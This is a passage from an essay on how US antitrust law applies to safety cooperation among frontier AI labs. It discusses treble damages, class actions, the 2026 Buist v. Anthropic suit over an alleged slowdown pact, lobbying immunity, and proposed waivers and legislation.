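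In 2004 Congress extended both protections to organizations that develop voluntary standards. To qualify, an organization must have an open process, a balance of interests, due process, a way to appeal and decisions by consensus. The Partnership on AI, as Hua and Belfield described it, might not have qualified, because it lacked a formal vote and they mentioned no right of appeal. The Frontier Model Forum could have difficulty showing a balance of interests, because its members, as listed by Felstead, are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

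The 2004 amendment protects the standards organization but not the participating companies. If it had been in force at the time of *Hydrolevel*, the engineering society might have limited its liability to single damages by filing a notice, while McDonnell & Miller would still have faced treble damages. Labs that want protection for themselves may therefore do better to sign a joint research agreement and file a notice of it, since that protection covers all the partners. An informal understanding is less secure, because the guarantee of rule-of-reason treatment for joint ventures applies only to making or performing a contract. Neither form of protection prevents the government from suing.

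Abbott, a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission, proposes further protection in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* (2026). He wants the agencies to state that they will not ordinarily challenge AI standards and tests with objective technical and safety goals. The statement would cover common red-teaming methods and categories for reporting incidents, as long as companies do not use safety as a pretext to exclude rivals or form a cartel. It would not bind private plaintiffs.

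### Where the EU advice fits US law

Hua and Belfield's advice on procedure matches US precedent well. The open process and independent experts they recommend would have made the abuses in Hydrolevel and Allied Tube harder to carry out. Their warning that companies must not use an auditor to pass secrets to each other also applies in the United States, where indirect exchanges can violate Section 1 just as direct ones can. Abbott recommends many of the same precautions, including aggregated data and independent administrators.

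The advice is sometimes stricter than US law requires. Section 1 imposes no general duty to give competitors access to a standard or a testing group on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Under *Northwest Wholesale*, a group without market power has considerable freedom to choose its members. Monitoring by rivals is also easier to defend in the United States, because the plaintiff would first have to prove harm to competition.

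The advice is incomplete for American labs in other respects. Making a standard voluntary offers limited protection, since the boiler code in *Hydrolevel* was only advisory until governments adopted it. Using a nonprofit does not remove the risk either, and may expose the nonprofit itself to treble damages. Hua and Belfield's article is about EU law, so it does not mention the notice that can reduce those damages to the actual loss. A US lab that followed all their advice on joint testing would still need to file that notice to qualify for the reduction.

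## Does the risk of lawsuits deter safety cooperation?

Hua and Belfield suggest that uncertainty about competition law might by itself deter companies from cooperating on safety, even if no regulator opened a case. They are writing about Europe, where private claims that follow a regulator's decision can be far larger than the fine. Their example is *Merricks v Mastercard*, a British lawsuit that sought £14 billion for 46 million consumers after the European Commission had found an infringement but imposed no fine.

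The claim later settled for £200 million, about 1.4 percent of the amount claimed. A tribunal approved the settlement in 2025, more than eight years after Merricks filed the case. The amount claimed was therefore a poor predictor of what Mastercard would pay, but the case was still long and costly. Several rules in US law make the worst outcome more expensive than it would be in Europe.

### What a US defendant can lose

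Private plaintiffs bring most US antitrust cases, and they do not have to wait for a regulator to act. Anyone who proves an injury to their business or property can recover three times their damages and a reasonable attorney's fee. In *Reiter v. Sonotone Corp.* (1979), the Supreme Court held that consumers who overpay have suffered such an injury. European claimants recover only their actual loss plus interest.

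One subscriber's loss would be too small to justify a lawsuit, so the main threat to AI labs is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Each participant in an illegal agreement is liable for the whole award, whatever its share of sales. In *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a defendant that pays more than its share cannot make the others contribute. EU law allows such claims.

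Suppose ten million people each pay $20 a month for an AI subscription, or $2.4 billion a year, and an illegal slowdown makes the subscriptions worth 10 percent less. The loss is $240 million, and trebling raises the award to $720 million. If three of four defendants settle for $40 million each, courts subtract that $120 million after trebling, and under these rules the fourth could owe the remaining $600 million. Each defendant therefore has a reason to settle before the others, even if it thinks the case is weak.

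The 10 percent loss would be hard to prove. Subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without the agreement and what the difference was worth to them. A programmer might value a faster upgrade highly, while someone who uses a chatbot for recipes might not notice it. In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend* (2013), the Supreme Court rejected a class of more than two million cable subscribers because their damages model did not isolate the harm caused by the conduct at issue. If the loss in the example were 1 percent, the trebled award would fall to $72 million.

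A lab's subscription terms might also limit its exposure. In *American Express Co. v. Italian Colors Restaurant* (2013), the Court enforced a contract that made merchants arbitrate antitrust claims individually, even though proving a claim would have cost each merchant more than it could win. A lab with a similar clause could try to keep its own subscribers out of a class action. But the clause might not bind a rival's subscribers, who could still hold the lab liable for the whole agreement.

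A violation of Section 1 is also a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and $1 million for an individual, and up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for clear per se offenses such as price fixing. Under the Justice Department's antitrust manual, prosecution may be inappropriate where the law is unsettled or the issues are truly novel. Executives who openly negotiated a safety agreement would therefore probably face civil claims rather than criminal charges.

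### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four consumers brought such a claim against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, 2026, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and they seek treble damages and an injunction, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Vanderpool (2026) links to the complaint, docket number 3:26-cv-10693.

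The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports:

- In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.
- On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day.
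- Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption.
- The day after that, Stan reports, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks before.

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." According to Stan, they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses, and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

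The plaintiffs allege that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. They sued only six days after the essay appeared, so any loss by then was small. In the invented example, six days of subscriptions cost $40 million, and a 10 percent loss would come to $12 million after trebling. Damages would grow if a slowdown continued. An injunction depends less on past losses, because plaintiffs can obtain one by proving a threatened injury.

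The plaintiffs object to a private agreement that replaces each company's own responsibility for safety, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The plaintiffs' lead attorney, Nick Rowley, argues that leaving AI safety to self-serving agreements among powerful companies could lead to disaster. News reports up to early December 2026 do not mention a ruling on either the facts or the law.

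### Can public statements amount to an agreement?

Hua and Belfield warn that the European Commission might infer a common understanding if several labs publicly adopted the Assist Clause in response to one another. A US plaintiff would need more than matching announcements. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), consumers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. They cited the companies' similar behavior and a newspaper interview in which one chief executive said that competing in a neighbor's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Supreme Court dismissed the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for staying in its own territory.

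Under *Twombly*, plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct alone is not enough. The Court wanted judges to apply this test early because searching for and handing over documents in antitrust cases can be so expensive that defendants settle weak cases to avoid it. If several labs each published an Assist Clause for an independent reason and had no private contact, they would have a good chance of getting a lawsuit dismissed.

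The AI subscribers suing in *Buist* have more to support their claim. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial court to infer a conspiracy without direct proof that they had agreed with one another, partly because each risked losing business if it acted alone. The July statement could help the subscribers make the same point, since its signatories acknowledged that competition discouraged any lab from slowing down by itself.

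A dispute over airline capacity is a closer comparison, and it shows that public statements can support a claim that lasts for years. Passengers accused American, Delta, Southwest and United of agreeing to limit the number of seats they offered, and relied partly on executives' public remarks about "capacity discipline." A federal judge refused to dismiss the case in 2016. Southwest and American later settled for a total of $60 million without admitting wrongdoing, and in 2023 the judge declined to rule for Delta and United before trial.

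The passengers, however, could point to what the airlines had done with their capacity. The AI subscribers have to show that the labs went beyond sharing an opinion and committed to a slower pace. Altman's favorable reply to an essay is weak evidence of that. Lehane's remark is more useful because it confirms direct contact between rivals, but joint work on safety tests would explain that contact equally well. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages that might settle the question.

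The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver showed that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's decision not to wait showed intent. This is not persuasive evidence of an agreement, because a careful executive might raise the legal risk before agreeing to anything. But if courts accept the argument, companies will have a reason to keep questions about antitrust law private.

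A company can face legal action over a proposal that every rival ignores. Section 1 does not apply without an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can challenge an invitation to collude under a separate statute. In 2006 the publisher Valassis settled such a case after its chief executive used a call with investors to outline terms for ending a price war.

### Asking the government for rules

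The labs have firmer protection when they lobby the government together. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, named after two Supreme Court decisions from the 1960s, is the immunity for joint lobbying that the steel producer claimed in *Allied Tube*. It covers the July statement's request for government help and would also cover a request for an antitrust exemption. A court may still admit such requests as evidence of the purpose of other conduct.

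The doctrine does not allow competitors to impose a rule themselves while they wait for the government to adopt it. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, D.C., stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They wanted legislation, and the city did raise the fees, but the Supreme Court still held the boycott illegal. If labs agreed to delay their models until Congress passed a safety law, a court could hold that agreement illegal too.

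Informal approval from officials does not provide immunity either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not defend price fixing by showing that government employees had known about it and tacitly approved. On September 29, 2026, eleven days after the subscribers sued, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Those subjects carry little antitrust risk, but signing the accord at the White House would not protect a side agreement on release dates.

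### Has the risk stopped anything?

Hua and Belfield did not try to measure deterrence, and they say their paper does not examine how likely companies are to cooperate. But they give two reasons why companies might cooperate despite fierce rivalry. First, governments and the public expect safe AI, so a company that falls short can suffer commercially. Second, some projects, such as shared benchmarks and incident reports, can benefit every participant. Both incentives could outweigh a small legal risk.

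Amodei's request for government help is the clearest sign that antitrust law worries a leading lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted the government to mediate discussions between labs, or at least to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need an exemption or new legislation to begin.

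The labs have continued to cooperate on less risky projects. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, before anyone had offered them a waiver, and the lawsuit did not end joint public commitments, as the White House accord shows. But neither is a good test of whether companies would slow down together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the White House terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

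Neither the waiver request nor the reporting on the lawsuit identifies a safety project that a lab abandoned because of antitrust law. This is weak evidence that no such project exists, since companies rarely announce ideas their lawyers have rejected. Legal advice may also have changed projects without stopping them, for example by confining tests to released models. It is equally possible that labs mention antitrust law when they would have refused to slow down anyway. The signatories of the July statement blamed competitive pressure, which would remain even if Congress removed the legal risk.

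The available evidence supports a limited version of Hua and Belfield's claim. Antitrust law probably discourages explicit agreements on the pace of AI development, where the legal risk is highest, but it has not prevented shared testing or public commitments on audits.

### Waivers, guidance and legislation

Some companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown as well as talks, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The headline indicates that the administration suspects the companies of trying to protect their position. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of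 the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

Congress is divided over an AI antitrust exemption. Senators sought to add one to the annual defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), but Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption, because they could use it to collude.

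Who grants a waiver matters as much as what it covers. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but they cannot stop private plaintiffs, so their promise would not have prevented *Buist*. Congress could block private suits by passing an exemption. In 2015, a year after the two agencies had issued reassuring guidance, it gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, but kept price fixing and market allocation illegal. A similar law could protect exchanges about dangerous AI capabilities without permitting agreements on release dates.

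The president already has one narrow power of this kind. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defense, and gives participants a defense against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Officials would have to supervise the process, whereas Amodei suggested that the government need not take part in the labs' discussions. Using the power for AI safety would also require an administration that wanted the labs to coordinate.

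Others think existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can cooperate more than the waiver debate suggests, through several routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. For *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether a coordinated slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The experts were invited contributors, so their answers do not measure opinion among antitrust lawyers generally.

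Guidance has become scarcer since Hua and Belfield wrote. The 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors included a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. The FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw the guidelines in December 2024, and the Justice Department joined the withdrawal. Ferguson, then a commissioner, voted against. The agencies called the guidelines outdated and referred companies to the statutes and case law. The safety zone would have been of limited use to the leading labs, because a project that included most of them would probably have left fewer than three comparable rivals outside it, and the zone never covered per se illegal agreements.

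In 2026 the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance, and Abbott responded with his proposal on AI standards and tests. Clearer guidance was still under discussion when the Chamber published its experts' answers on November 17. Such guidance could reassure labs about shared testing and incident reports, and a court might find it persuasive. It would do little to reassure labs about agreeing to slow down unless the agencies said that rivals may agree to delay product releases.

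Under Felstead's analysis, a lab that pauses because a law requires it does not violate antitrust law, so it would need no waiver. In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators with access similar to employees', regulate the pace of frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He described the steps Anthropic had already taken as voluntary and unilateral, and the *Buist* plaintiffs say they accept slowdowns of that kind.
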